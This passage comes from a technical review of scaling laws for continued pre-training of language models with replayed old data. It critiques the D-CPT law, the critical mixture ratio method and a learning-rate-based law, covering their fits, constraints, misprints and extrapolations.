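The formula includes ε to account for adaptability and r^η to account for the implicit trend. Without r^η, an extra token would have the same benefit at every ratio. To check the implicit trend, they continued training the 1.8-billion-parameter model on legal text and measured how much the general loss changed over every 5,000 training steps. The loss fell faster at higher replay ratios, for run lengths between 0.7 and 6.6 billion tokens. Their plot starts at 20% replay, so it doesn't cover the range that most developers use.

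Consistency takes one line of algebra. Fix r at some value r₀, and the law becomes

L = E₀ + A/N^α + B₀/D^β, with E₀ = E + C/(r₀ + ε)^γ and B₀ = B·r₀^η

This is the Chinchilla law with a different irreducible loss and a different amount of reducible loss. The exponents α and β are the same at every replay ratio.

The explicit trends are the least reliable of the four. Loss does not always fall as r rises. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that mixing some pre-training text into fine-tuning can lower the loss on the fine-tuning domain itself, especially for small models. Que and colleagues avoided this case by using domains with plenty of text. The claim that loss always falls as D rises is a bigger problem, because it is false at low replay ratios.

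### The runs behind the fit

The base models were Qwen-1.5 with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters. The six new domains were code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. The medical text was in Chinese and the rest in English. The old data came from Dolma, a public collection of general text. Each domain had nine mixtures, with replay ratios of 0%, 10%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 90% and 100%, so only two were below 20%.

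The preprint by Que and colleagues gives inconsistent run lengths. Its main text gives 20,000 steps, but the paper also reports covering up to 26 billion tokens. Each step is 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 131,072 tokens, so 20,000 steps would be only 2.6 billion tokens. The appendix gives 200,000 steps, or 26.2 billion tokens, and the published version corrects the main text to match.

They measured validation loss every 1,000 steps, which gives 200 data points per run. Three model sizes and nine replay ratios make 27 runs per domain, or 5,400 points for fitting nine constants. Neighbouring points on a run are nearly duplicates, so they add little information. When they kept only 40 of the 200 measurements per run, R² changed from 0.9977 to 0.9976 for general loss and from 0.9937 to 0.9936 for domain loss.

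There are also only three model sizes, and the three constants E, A and α can match almost any three levels of loss. A good fit across these sizes is therefore little evidence that A/N^α is the right way to describe how loss depends on model size.

The learning rate followed a single declining schedule over each run. A measurement at 3 billion tokens comes from early in a 26-billion-token run, when the learning rate was still high. A developer who plans a 3-billion-token run would lower the learning rate within those 3 billion tokens and probably get a lower loss. D in the fitted law is therefore closer to the number of tokens trained on so far than to the full length of a run.

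All of this took about 150,000 A100 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one GPU for 17 years. Que and colleagues call the cost of fitting scaling laws prohibitive for most people.

### Five candidate forms

Que and colleagues compared five formulas that all start with E + A/N^α. The scores are averages over the six domains, with every data point included in the fit.

| Form | Terms after E + A/N^α | Constants | R², general loss | R², domain loss |
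|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | B/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ | 8 | 0.9945 | 0.9767 |
| Shared power | (B/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ)^η | 9 | 0.9965 | 0.9783 |
| D-CPT law | B·r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ | 9 | 0.9968 | 0.9796 |
| Exponential | B·b^r/D^β + C/c^r | 8 | 0.9936 | 0.9784 |
| Effective tokens | B/(rD + (1 − r)σ)^β | 6 | 0.9496 | 0.9512 |

Effective tokens does far worse than the other four forms, which are close together. The Huber scores on general loss show the same pattern: 0.0048 for the D-CPT law, 0.0050 to 0.0066 for the next three, and 0.0328 for effective tokens. These scores are useful only for comparing the forms. At the threshold Que and colleagues used, a 1% error adds about 0.00001, so the scores must be sums over thousands of points if they were reported at that same threshold.

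The choice of formula depended more on the requirements than on the scores. The plain sum violates the implicit trend because its D term does not include r. The shared power does not reduce to the Chinchilla law at a fixed ratio. The exponential form can violate the explicit trends because b^r can grow faster than C/c^r shrinks. The D-CPT law has the same weakness, which Que and colleagues fix by constraining its constants. A similar constraint would work for the exponential form.

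The exponential form also falls behind the D-CPT law mainly because of medicine, where its R² on general loss is 0.9735, against 0.9934 for the D-CPT law. In code, mathematics, law and chemistry, the exponential form has the higher R² on general loss. Without medicine, its average R² on general loss is 0.9976, against 0.9974 for the D-CPT law, and it has one constant fewer.

The paper's headline figures, an R² above 0.97 and a Huber loss below 0.02, are also averages, and some individual fits are worse. The D-CPT law's fit to domain loss has an R² of 0.958 in medicine and a Huber loss of 0.022 in music.

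In the published version, Que and colleagues add two more forms that meet all four requirements. One replaces r^η with e^r, and the other with (r + ε)^η. Their R² values for general loss are 0.9963 and 0.9969, nearly the same as the D-CPT law's 0.9968. Que and colleagues accept that a better form may exist but don't think it matters much. However, the forms differ at zero replay, where the D-CPT law predicts that general loss stays flat as training continues and the two alternatives predict that it falls. Fit scores covering all ratios from 0% to 100% can't distinguish the forms, even though they differ in the part of the range where developers have to choose. Dai and Zheng make a related point when they call fitted mixing laws "black boxes", because a good fit doesn't show whether a law will hold at larger scales or on other data.

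### Why discounted tokens fit so badly

Counting effective tokens is the most intuitive of the five. If a token of unrelated text is worth, say, a tenth of a relevant one, a run's effective length is its relevant tokens plus a tenth of the rest. That length can replace D in the Chinchilla law, and σ is the discount.

However, both versions of the paper print the effective length as rD + (1 − r)σ, with no D in the second term. As printed, the formula counts all the unrelated text as a fixed number of tokens for a given r, whether there are 1 billion or 20 billion tokens of it. If the fitting code matches the printed formula, the poor score is little evidence for or against discounting. Restoring the missing D makes the formula consistent with the Chinchilla law but breaks the implicit trend, because each extra token would then reduce the loss by less when the share of relevant text is higher.

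The same idea has worked better in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs that mixed scarce text, such as German, with plentiful English, using models of 101 to 805 million parameters. Its formula adds the generic and target tokens, with a fitted weight for the value of a target token relative to a generic one. *ATLAS* (2025), a scaling law for multilingual models, goes further and fits a separate weight for each of several related languages.

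Sedova and colleagues trained their models from scratch, which probably explains much of the difference. A new model has everything to learn, so almost any text lowers almost any loss. An existing model has already learned what the domains have in common, and text from a new domain can raise its general loss, as it did in the chemistry run. A new-domain token can therefore have negative value for general loss, which a positive discount can't represent.

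### Fitting with constraints

The D-CPT law doesn't automatically meet its own requirements. Raising r makes B·r^η/D^β larger and C/(r + ε)^γ smaller, and the total falls only if the second effect wins. The contest is closest when r is 1 and the run is at its shortest. Que and colleagues show that the loss falls with r everywhere if two conditions hold:

- η > 1;
- C > B·η·(1 + ε)^(γ+1) / (γ·D_min^β), where D_min is the length at the first measurement, about 0.13 billion tokens.

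When they fitted the law without these conditions, the best constants sometimes violated the second one. They therefore set η = 1 + exp(η₁) and C = (the lower limit) + exp(c₁), and fitted the unrestricted numbers η₁ and c₁ instead. An exponential is always positive, so both conditions always hold. They also fitted the logarithms of A, B and E, which keeps those constants positive.

The fitted curves can't be evidence that loss falls with r, because the fitting procedure allows no other result. The constraint also lets the shortest run affect the whole curve. The early measurements, where B/D^β is largest, set a minimum for C, and the same C applies at 0.13 billion tokens and at 26 billion.

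The search uses L-BFGS, a standard method that starts from a guess and reduces the error until it reaches a nearby minimum. With nine constants there can be many minima, and the published grid of starting guesses has more than 50,000 combinations. Even with that many, the fits still depend heavily on the starting values. Que and colleagues don't report how much the recommended replay ratio differs between two fits of nearly equal quality, which is what a developer would most want to know.

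### What D leaves out

D counts only the tokens of the continued run, because the length of the original training is already fixed. Including the original tokens would also hide the effect of the new run. For a model first trained on 2 trillion tokens, another 26 billion would raise D by 1.3%, and B/D^β would barely change.

Because the D-CPT law leaves out the original training, it gives the wrong loss as D approaches 0. When D is 0 the model is unchanged, so the formula should return its starting loss, which was 2.86 in the chemistry example. With any replay, however, the term B·r^η/D^β goes to infinity as D goes to 0. With zero replay, that term vanishes and the formula gives E + A/N^α + C/ε^γ, which is the loss after heavy forgetting, even for a model that hasn't trained on anything new.

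The formula's prediction at zero tokens need not equal the measured starting loss. This matters because a limit on forgetting compares the predicted final loss with the measured starting loss. A 3% limit on a starting loss of 2.86 allows a rise of 0.086. If the predicted loss is wrong by 1%, about 0.029, the allowance shrinks or grows by a third.

It also means that the constants apply only to the models used to fit them. E, A and α include the effect of how much text each Qwen model originally saw, so a model of the same size with a different training history would need a new fit.

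At a fixed ratio, the law can divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens, as the Chinchilla law does. For legal text at 50% replay and a budget of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, a side calculation in the paper gave an optimum of 15.5 billion parameters and 0.54 billion tokens. That is one token for every 29 parameters, whereas the Chinchilla rule is 20 tokens for every parameter. The two rules don't conflict, because the budget leaves out the compute already used to train the larger Qwen model. In a test with that budget, the domain loss was 1.49 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 1.42 for 1.8 billion, 1.36 for 4 billion and 1.31 for 14 billion. The loss was still falling at the largest size tested, so the test can't show that the optimum is near 15.5 billion.

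Other researchers have dealt with the starting point directly. The law by Wang and colleagues takes the loss the model would have had if it had kept training on old text and adds a term for the change of data. This term is zero at the start of the continued run, so the prediction begins at the original model's loss. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) fits its law to runs that vary both the original and the continued token budgets. When fitted on models below 2.7 billion parameters, the law had an R² of 0.93 on runs at 2.7 billion. AutoScale, a formula in the survey by Liu and colleagues, adds a constant number of tokens to D. It is for pre-training, but a similar constant could represent an existing model's head start.

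### The failure below 10% replay

The most serious problem with the D-CPT law is that it predicts general loss will fall as training continues, but at low replay ratios the loss can rise. In an appendix, Que and colleagues plotted general loss against the length of the run for legal text and the model with 1.8 billion parameters, at ten replay ratios (the usual nine plus 5%). Above 10% replay, general loss fell steadily, as the law predicts. At 5% and 0%, it rose steadily. Almost all the domains behaved this way. The ratio at which the effect of more training changes sign was between 0% and 10% in all six domains, but it differs from one domain to another, and locating it more precisely would take many more runs.

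Within the fitting procedure, no choice of constants can make the predicted loss rise with D, because D appears only in the term B·r^η/D^β and B is positive. At 5% replay, where the actual loss rises, the best fit is a nearly flat line through the middle of the curve. Its predictions are too high for short runs and too low for long ones. The error in long runs is more dangerous, because a developer who trusts the formula will expect less forgetting than actually happens and will replay too little.

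Que and colleagues argue that predictions in this region are meaningless, for two reasons. The first is that people rarely care about very small ratios, since the turning point is below 5% in most domains. That is hard to reconcile with their own example, where general loss was still rising at 5% replay, and it doesn't match practice, where 5% to 10% replay is common. The law's recommended ratio for chemistry, 7.6%, is also between 0% and 10%, and Que and colleagues do not report which side of the chemistry turning point it is on.

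Their other reason is that a loss that rises with training defeats the purpose, since more compute would make the model worse. But the rising loss is the general loss, and the run is meant to lower the domain loss, which keeps falling. Some rise in general loss is an accepted side effect, and Que and colleagues' method for choosing a ratio sets a limit on that rise. A developer who limits the rise to 3% needs to know how fast general loss rises at 3%, 5% and 8% replay, and at those ratios the formula gets the sign of the change wrong.

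Que and colleagues suggest fitting the low-ratio runs separately, with a negative B, and finding the turning point where the two fitted laws cross. A negative B does make the predicted loss rise with D. But because the formula still contains r^η, the loss would rise fastest at the highest replay ratio in the group and not at all at 0%, the reverse of what happens. Adding a tenth constant, s, and replacing r^η with (r^η − s) would give a loss that, as D grows, falls above some ratio, rises below it, and rises fastest with no replay. They did not try this, so whether it fits is unknown.

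The law by Wang and colleagues has no such restriction. One part of their formula falls as training continues, while another, for the change of data, grows and then levels off. More replay shrinks the second part. General loss can therefore rise or fall, depending on which part is larger. In their experiments it rose throughout, rose and then partly recovered, or rose and then dropped below where it started, depending on how thoroughly the model had been trained beforehand and how different the new text was.

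The turning point therefore probably depends on how much the model can still learn from the replayed text. In the code runs by Que and colleagues, the general loss of the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 2.86 to roughly 2.7 at high replay ratios, so the model evidently still had something to learn from Dolma, the substitute for its original training data. A model with less left to learn would gain less from each replayed token, and its turning point could be well above 10%.

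## What is the largest share of new data a model can take without losing old abilities?

The D-CPT law cannot describe a general loss that rises during training, which is the pattern Gu and colleagues start from. In their runs, general loss usually rises when the model starts training on the new text and then falls, and the fall begins later when the mix contains more new text. Their critical mixture ratio is the largest share of new data at which the fall begins before the run ends. They propose a formula that predicts this ratio from the length of the run.

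### What counts as too much

The experiment used four models, with 460 million, 940 million, 1.6 billion and 3.1 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. Each model then continued training on mixes of general text and finance text, such as news, regulations and company announcements. Every mix totalled 20 billion tokens. The finance text made up 12.5%, 25%, 33.3%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the mix, so the replay ratios ranged from 87.5% down to 0%.

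A share is feasible if it meets two conditions:

- at the end of the run, general loss is at most 0.05 above its starting value (the tolerance, ε);
- at some point in the run, the combined objective F = domain loss + λ × (rise in general loss − ε) stops rising.

The critical ratio is the largest feasible share of new data. Domain loss falls throughout training, so the second condition depends on λ, the weight on general loss. Gu and colleagues used values from 100 to 7,000. With a weight that large, F depends almost entirely on general loss, and the condition in effect tests whether general loss has peaked.

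A share of new data can count as feasible even if general loss ends the run higher than it started. For the 460-million-parameter model, 25% new data (75% replay) counts as feasible, although general loss peaks at about 16 billion tokens and ends the run 0.008 above its starting value. Wang and colleagues use a stricter measure, the "turning length", which is the number of steps a model needs to return to its starting loss.

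### From losses to a ratio

The procedure has four steps.

1. Fit the loss at the end of the run against the new-data share R, using L = α·R^s + β, once for general loss and once for domain loss. This gives losses at untested shares and rules out any that break the tolerance.
2. For each model and each share, fit the change in loss since the start against the run length T, counted in units of 0.2 billion tokens. Domain loss gets one power of T plus a constant. General loss gets two powers, α₂·T^s₂ + α₃·T^s₃ + β₂, because a single power can't rise and then fall.
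3. Solve for the turning point T₀, where the slope of domain loss and λ times the slope of general loss cancel out. When λ is very large, this is the peak of general loss, at T₀ = [−α₂s₂ / (α₃s₃)]^(1/(s₃ − s₂)).
4. Each share now has a turning point. For each model size, fit R = α·T^s + β through these pairs, put in the planned run length and read off the critical share.

Gu and colleagues checked the first step at 25% new data, where the predicted domain losses were within 0.05% of the measured ones at all four sizes.

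Solving the third step with the constants Gu and colleagues published, and with λ very large, puts the peaks of general loss at these points, in billions of tokens:

| Model | 12.5% new (87.5% replay) | 25% new (75% replay) | 33.3% new (66.7% replay) | 50% new (50% replay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460M | 8 | 16 | 23 | 47 |
| 940M | 6 | 11 | 18 | 41 |
| 1.6B | 5 | 9 | 13 | 34 |
| 3.1B | 4 | 6 | 9 | 23 |

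The runs stopped at 20 billion tokens, so every larger number in the table is an extrapolation. With 25% new data, all four models peak within 20 billion tokens. With 33.3%, all but the smallest do, and with 50%, none do. The critical share for a 20-billion-token run must therefore be between 25% and 33.3% for the smallest model and between 33.3% and 50% for the others.

The formula's predictions fall inside those brackets. From the smallest model to the largest, it predicts 29.8%, 34.9%, 41.4% and 47.8% new data, or replay ratios of 70.2%, 65.1%, 58.6% and 52.2%. These ratios are several times the 5–25% that most researchers choose. For academic papers, the other domain tested, the figure for the smallest model was 36.7% new data, or 63.3% replay.

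Gu and colleagues didn't train a model at any of the predicted shares. The closest run is the 940-million-parameter model at 33.3%, 1.6 points below its predicted 34.9%. This gap isn't serious for a 20-billion-token run, because the formula only interpolates between neighbouring shares they tested. But they ran nothing longer than 20 billion tokens, so the predictions for longer runs are untested.

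The formula also applies to only one model size at a time, which Gu and colleagues list as a limitation. A developer who wants the critical share for a 3.1-billion-parameter model must run the trials at that size. Six trials of 20 billion tokens use 120 billion tokens in total, more than twice as many as the 50-billion-token run to which the paper extends its curves. The method saves compute only if the final run is much longer than the trials, in which case the prediction is a long extrapolation.

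### How strict the rule is

The critical ratios call for a lot of replay because of the peak condition, not the tolerance. The table shows results for the smallest model after 20 billion tokens. The domain losses are measured, and the rises in general loss come from the fitted curves.

| Replay ratio | New-data share | Rise in general loss | Domain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0.008 | 1.556 |
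| 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.011 | 1.539 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.017 | 1.512 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.032 | 1.484 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.149 | 1.463 |

Even with 25% replay, the rise in general loss is well within the tolerance of 0.05, and it is also within it for the other three models, at 0.019 to 0.026. A developer who cared only about staying within the tolerance would choose a replay ratio between 0% and 25%, not 70%. Moving from 66.7% to 25% replay raises general loss by about 0.02 and lowers domain loss by about 0.05. Of the five mixes in the table, 25% replay also gives the lowest sum of the two losses.

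Gu and colleagues say that their conclusions don't depend on the value of the tolerance. This is true for any tolerance above about 0.02, but only because the peak condition already excludes everything the tolerance would exclude.

The exclusion comes from the weight λ. In the textbook form of Lagrange multipliers, the method they use, the multiplier on a limit is zero whenever the solution stays inside that limit. Here the rise stays inside the limit, but λ is still at least 100, so one unit of general loss counts as much as at least 100 units of domain loss. With λ = 1, the smallest model would pass both conditions at 75% new data. A heavy weight on old abilities can be reasonable, for instance if the model has many other users, but it is a choice, and the critical ratio depends heavily on it.

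Some of the peaks are also very flat. For the smallest model at 25% new data, the fitted general loss peaks at 16 billion tokens and has fallen by only 0.00005 when the run ends at 20 billion. The R² of 0.987 for that curve implies typical errors of about 0.0001, twice the size of the fall. (The mean squared error in the same table implies much smaller errors, and the two figures seem incompatible.) Gu and colleagues concede that the downturn is "not easily noticeable" on one curve they count as feasible, for the 940-million-parameter model at 33.3% new data, and it would be too small for a user of the model to notice.

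### Constants that the data barely pin down

For the smallest model at 75% new data, the fitted change in domain loss is

257.8·T^(−0.00022) − 258.0

This looks odd, and it is. When an exponent s is tiny, T^s is almost exactly 1 + s·ln T, so the expression is in effect

−0.179 − 0.057·ln T

The two differ by about 0.0001 over the whole run. The data describe a logarithm, and the fitting program, which only had powers to work with, imitated one by subtracting two huge numbers. Only the product of the coefficient and the exponent matters for such a curve, and many different pairs give the same product. The published fits for the smallest model show this:

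| New-data share | Replay ratio | Coefficient | Exponent | Size of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 257.8 | −0.00022 | 0.057 |
| 50% | 50% | 227.1 | −0.00023 | 0.052 |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 97.3 | −0.00050 | 0.049 |
| 25% | 75% | 24.6 | −0.00190 | 0.047 |
| 12.5% | 87.5% | 0.72 | −0.08343 | 0.060 |

The coefficient varies about 360-fold, while the product barely changes. Taken literally, the first row also implies that the domain loss would fall by 258 with enough training, even though a loss can't go below zero.

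For domain loss this is mostly harmless, because the curve fits well within the run and a large λ makes domain loss nearly irrelevant to the turning point. General loss matters more. At 50% new data, the two power terms for the smallest model are 1.764 and −1.748 after 20 billion tokens, so the loss rises by only 0.016. The data determine that difference but not each term separately, and where the curve turns beyond the end of the run depends on how the two terms continue to cancel.

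One fit can't be reproduced from its printed values. For the largest model with no replay, the second coefficient is printed as 0.00000 and its exponent as 3.43. At T = 100, T^3.43 is about 7 million, so a coefficient that rounds to 0.00000 could add up to 36 to the predicted loss.

### What the formula gives for longer runs

The final step has the same weakness. Gu and colleagues fit R = α·T^s + β with these constants:

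| Model | α | s | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460M | 0.225 | 0.269 | −0.481 |
| 940M | 0.752 | 0.137 | −1.066 |
| 1.6B | −2.364 | −0.151 | 1.592 |
| 3.1B | −2.537 | −0.421 | 0.844 |

The exponent is positive for the two smaller models, so their critical share grows without limit as the run gets longer. It is negative for the two larger ones, so their share levels off, at 159% for one and 84.4% for the other. All four formulas come within one percentage point of the four peaks in the earlier table, so they were probably fitted to those peaks. A formula with three constants can come close to almost any four such points. For every model, at least one of the four peaks lies beyond the end of the run, and for the smallest model two do.

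At T = 100, which is 20 billion tokens, the constants reproduce the published shares. Longer runs give the following, with the replay ratio in brackets:

| Model | 20B tokens | 50B tokens | 200B tokens | New-data share passes 100% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460M | 29.8% (70.2%) | 51.6% (48.4%) | 96.7% (3.3%) | 217B tokens |
| 940M | 34.9% (65.1%) | 53.8% (46.2%) | 87.4% (12.6%) | 316B tokens |
| 1.6B | 41.4% (58.6%) | 56.7% (43.3%) | 76.1% (23.9%) | 1.9T tokens |
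| 3.1B | 47.8% (52.2%) | 59.5% (40.5%) | 70.5% (29.5%) | never |

Gu and colleagues plot their curves up to T = 250, which is 50 billion tokens at 0.2 billion per unit (a caption mistakenly says 500 billion). Larger models still tolerate more new text at that length, but the gap between the smallest and the largest has shrunk from 18 points to 8. In the formula, the order has fully reversed by about 84 billion tokens, with the smallest model tolerating the most. At 200 billion tokens, the formula recommends 3.3% replay for the smallest model and 29.5% for the largest. It also fails for runs under about 2.5 billion tokens, where it gives every model a negative share.

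The reversal happens because the peaks move at different rates. When the new-data share rises from 33.3% to 50%, the peak moves out by a factor of 2.0 for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest. If this difference continues, the curves must cross.

It is unclear whether this continues beyond the end of the runs. At 75% new data, the fitted general-loss curves peak at about 99 billion tokens for the smallest model, 139 billion for the 1.6-billion-parameter model and 170 billion for the largest, so the order is reversed here too. But these peaks lie at five to eight times the length of the runs, and the 940-million-parameter model has no peak at that share because its fitted loss keeps rising indefinitely. The formula for that model nevertheless makes 75% new data feasible from about 123 billion tokens onwards.

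The reversal disappears with a different formula. The usual way to keep a fitted share between 0 and 1 is to fit a straight line to its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), against ln T. Fitted to the same four peaks for each model, this line gives 84% new data for the smallest model at 200 billion tokens and 92% for the largest, so the larger model still tolerates more. The line has only two constants and misses some of the largest model's peaks by up to four percentage points, so it isn't obviously better. But two reasonable curves fitted to the same peaks give opposite answers about which model needs more replay, so these runs can't settle the question.

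Gu and colleagues also suggest that with unlimited data and compute the critical share would approach 100%, since every curve would eventually turn down, but this doesn't match their own fits. With no replay, the fitted general loss of the three smaller models rises indefinitely and is already above the tolerance at 20 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues found that general loss moves towards the value it would have in a model trained from scratch on the new mix. If the original model was already better than that, further training never brings its general loss back to where it started. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* also reports that forgetting grows with the amount of new data, but its experiments are short fine-tuning runs on small data sets, so they are weaker evidence about a run of 200 billion tokens.

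### Do larger models tolerate more new text?

Within 20 billion tokens, larger models reach the peak sooner in these experiments, and this result doesn't depend on extrapolation. At 25% new data, the peak comes at 16 billion tokens for the smallest model and 6 billion for the largest, with the other two in order between them. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model with more parameters has the capacity to absorb the finance text without overwriting what it already knows.

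Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, found a trend in the same direction in larger models. They continued training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on Portuguese web text, for 58.7 billion tokens each. Some runs used only legal, medical or accounting pages, 8.4 billion tokens seen seven times, and none replayed old text. The larger specialised models forgot less general knowledge, as tested with English exam questions. But the researchers give a different explanation, that larger models reached their best score on the new domain after fewer steps, so a developer who stops there trains them for less time. This doesn't show that a large model forgets less over a run of equal length.

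Wang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They measured the rise in general loss caused by the change of data in models of 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and found that the three curves nearly coincide. If the same held at 7 or 70 billion parameters, they argue, large models would be more vulnerable on general text, though they would also adapt better to the new domain. They note that their models are far smaller than those in common use. In the finance runs, by contrast, the rise shrinks as models grow. With no replay, the fitted general loss rises by 0.149 at 460 million parameters, 0.105 at 940 million and 0.077 at 1.6 billion.

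Part of the disagreement may come from how thoroughly each model was trained beforehand. All four models in the finance experiments were first trained on 200 billion tokens, which is 435 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 65 for the largest. The largest probably had more left to learn from general text, so each replayed token would lower its general loss by more and the peak would come sooner. If so, the trend would reflect the number of earlier training tokens per parameter rather than size itself. Training every model on the same number of tokens per parameter would have separated the two explanations.

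## How do the learning rate and the length of the original training change the answer?

The D-CPT law by Que and colleagues and the law by Gu and colleagues predict loss from the length and data mixture of the continued run. Neither includes the learning rate or the length of the original training, although both affect how much a model forgets. Wang and colleagues built their law around the learning rate. *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws* (Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues, 2025) adds the length of the original training to the D-CPT law.

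### A move between two curves

Wang and colleagues compare a model that is pre-trained on FineWeb and then switched to Knowledge-Pile with two models that never switch. One keeps training on FineWeb, and the other trains on Knowledge-Pile from scratch. All three follow the same learning rate schedule. The researchers call the loss curves of the two models that never switch the hidden pre-training curves. After the switch, the first model's loss leaves the FineWeb curve and moves towards the Knowledge-Pile curve.

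The law turns this into a formula:

L = L₀ + A·(S_old + S)^−α − C₁·G_old − C₂·G + B·(1 − (1 + E·S)^−β)

S is the sum of the learning rates of all the steps in the continued run, and S_old is the same sum for the original training, so a step at half the learning rate counts as half a step. The first two terms are the loss of a model that keeps training on FineWeb at a constant learning rate.

G and G_old measure annealing, the lowering of the learning rate towards the end of a run. Loss usually drops quickly during annealing, and the law treats this drop as a separate gain. Each cut in the learning rate adds to G over roughly the next thousand steps, until it has added about 1,000 times the size of the cut. Raising the rate subtracts from G in the same way.

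The last term is the distribution shift, the difference between the model's loss and the FineWeb curve. It starts at zero and levels off at B, which is positive for general loss and negative for domain loss. Wang and colleagues made the switch at several points in the original training, at a constant learning rate, and the shifts overlapped, so S_old doesn't appear in this term.

The general loss fitted to the replay runs has L₀ = 3.067, A = 0.480, α = 0.510 and C₁ = 0.280. After 40,000 steps at a rate of 0.0002, S_old is 8 and the second term is 0.166. Lowering the rate to zero then brings G_old to about 0.2 and reduces the loss by about 0.056. The same reduction at the full rate would take about 50,000 more steps.

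Most of the experiments used the smallest model, with 106 million parameters, and Knowledge-Pile as the new text. The researchers also trained that model on Pile-of-Law, a collection of legal documents. The scaling law without replay had an R² of 0.9944 on general loss and 0.9993 on domain loss.

To cover several model sizes, they added a Chinchilla-style term for the number of parameters. They let the annealing gain depend on size but kept the shift independent of it, since the shift had hardly varied between their three models. Model size therefore hardly affects the best mixture in this law, much as in the D-CPT law.

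### Signs and ratios in the replay version

To include replay, Wang and colleagues multiply the shift by an exponential function of the mixture. With ρ for the replay ratio, the fitted shift in general loss is

0.276 × (1 − (1 + 99.35·S)^−β) × (1 − e^(−3.238(1 − ρ)))

The shift is largest with no replay and disappears when all the text is old. The published fit gives no value for β. For domain loss, the general formula has +B·(e^(a(1 − ρ)) − 1), and the published fit has −0.526 × (e^(5.696(1 − ρ)) − 1). The signs agree if B is negative, but with no replay the factor in parentheses is about 297, so the shift could lower a loss of about 3 by as much as 156, which is implausible. The formula can only give sensible losses if β is very small.

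The formula as printed also has the wrong shape, because it gives a run with 50% replay only 5.5% of the domain gain of a run without replay. In the German sweep by Ibrahim and colleagues, a model trained with 50% replay learned German nearly as well as one without, with a loss of 1.22 against 1.11.

A minus sign has probably gone missing from the exponent. If the factor is 0.526 × (e^(−5.696(1 − ρ)) − 1), the domain loss falls by at most 0.52, and most of the gain survives moderate replay. The table gives the shift at each replay ratio as a percentage of the shift without replay:

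| Replay ratio | General loss | Domain loss, as printed | Domain loss, with the minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 56% | 99.7% |
| 25% | 95% | 24% | 99% |
| 50% | 83% | 5.5% | 95% |
| 75% | 58% | 1% | 76% |

Another mismatch is in the annealing term for domain loss, which depends on the new-data share in the general formula but on the replay ratio in the fitted version. The general formula matches the researchers' explanation that more replay weakens the annealing gain on new text. The mistake barely matters, because the term changes by only about 0.002 between 0% and 100% replay.

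The general-loss column is a bigger concern, because it has no obvious misprint. According to the fit, 10% replay removes less than 2% of the shift, but it removed 79% of the rise in general loss in the German sweep and about 85% in the SlimPajama sweep. The fitted curve is steep where replay is plentiful and flat where it is scarce, the reverse of what those sweeps found. A good overall fit to the loss curves can hide this problem, but the fit would be little help to a developer choosing between 5% and 20% replay.

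### The weight on old data and the best ratio

Wang and colleagues use the law to choose the replay ratio that minimises a weighted sum of the changes in the two losses. They reason that if a model started from random values, the best replay ratio would equal the weight on old data, so a weight of 0.3 would call for 30% old text. A pre-trained model has already learned the old data, so its best ratio differs from the weight. Their curve of best ratio against weight passes above and below the line where the two are equal.

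The printed formula can't produce such a curve. Both of its shift terms bend the same way, so the weighted sum is always lowest at 0% or 100% replay. With the minus sign restored, and the same β in both formulas, the best ratios are:

| Weight on general loss | Best replay ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 100% |

This does oscillate around the line, which is good evidence that the sign is missing. Developers should replay less than the weight suggests if they care mostly about the new domain, and more if they care mostly about old abilities. The low end of the table depends on the doubtful general-loss curve, though. If small amounts of replay help as much as they did in the sweeps, zero replay is unlikely to be best at a weight of 0.2.

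Gupta and colleagues varied the peak learning rate and found that it offers a second way to control forgetting. In the law, a higher peak makes S grow faster, so both losses change sooner. Putting more weight on old data therefore lowers the best peak rate under the law, as well as raising the best replay ratio. A replay ratio that keeps forgetting within a limit at one learning rate may not do so at a higher one.

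### Where the original run stopped

Developers usually anneal the learning rate almost to zero before releasing a model, because that gives the lowest loss. Wang and colleagues define a model's loss potential as the final learning rate of its original training divided by the peak rate. The loss potential is 1 if the rate never fell and 0 if it fell to zero.

Models with higher loss potential reached a lower domain loss in continued training. This was partly inevitable when the continued run started at the original run's final learning rate, since a model whose rate had ended near zero could hardly learn anything. But the result also held when the researchers first raised the rate, for instance to 10% of the original peak. They recommend that developers of open models also release a version with high loss potential.

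The length of the original training also determines whether general loss can return to the value it had at the switch to the new mix. It can do so only if the switch comes before the critical point, which is when general loss in the original training reaches the level at which it would settle on the new mix. The turning length is how long this return takes.

The fitted constants give a rough estimate of the critical point. At a constant learning rate and without replay, general loss settles at about 3.33, which the model reaches after about 16,000 steps (64 billion tokens) on FineWeb. With 50% replay, it settles at 3.29, which the model reaches after about 23,000 steps. More replay therefore makes the critical point come later, but a model trained for 40,000 steps is past it in both cases.

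All of this requires information that developers of released models rarely publish. Wang and colleagues tried to do without it for LLaMA3.2-1B, a model from Meta. They substituted C4 web text from the public RedPajama collection for the old data, assumed that the original learning rate had ended at zero, and fitted S_old as an unknown constant. They then continued training on Pile-of-Law, fitted the law to the early part of the run and predicted the rest. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones on both the legal text and C4. They got a similar result with one of their own models when they treated its training history as unknown. The law in these tests had no replay term, so the results support using it to forecast loss over time, but not to choose a replay ratio.

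### When a different schedule reverses the result

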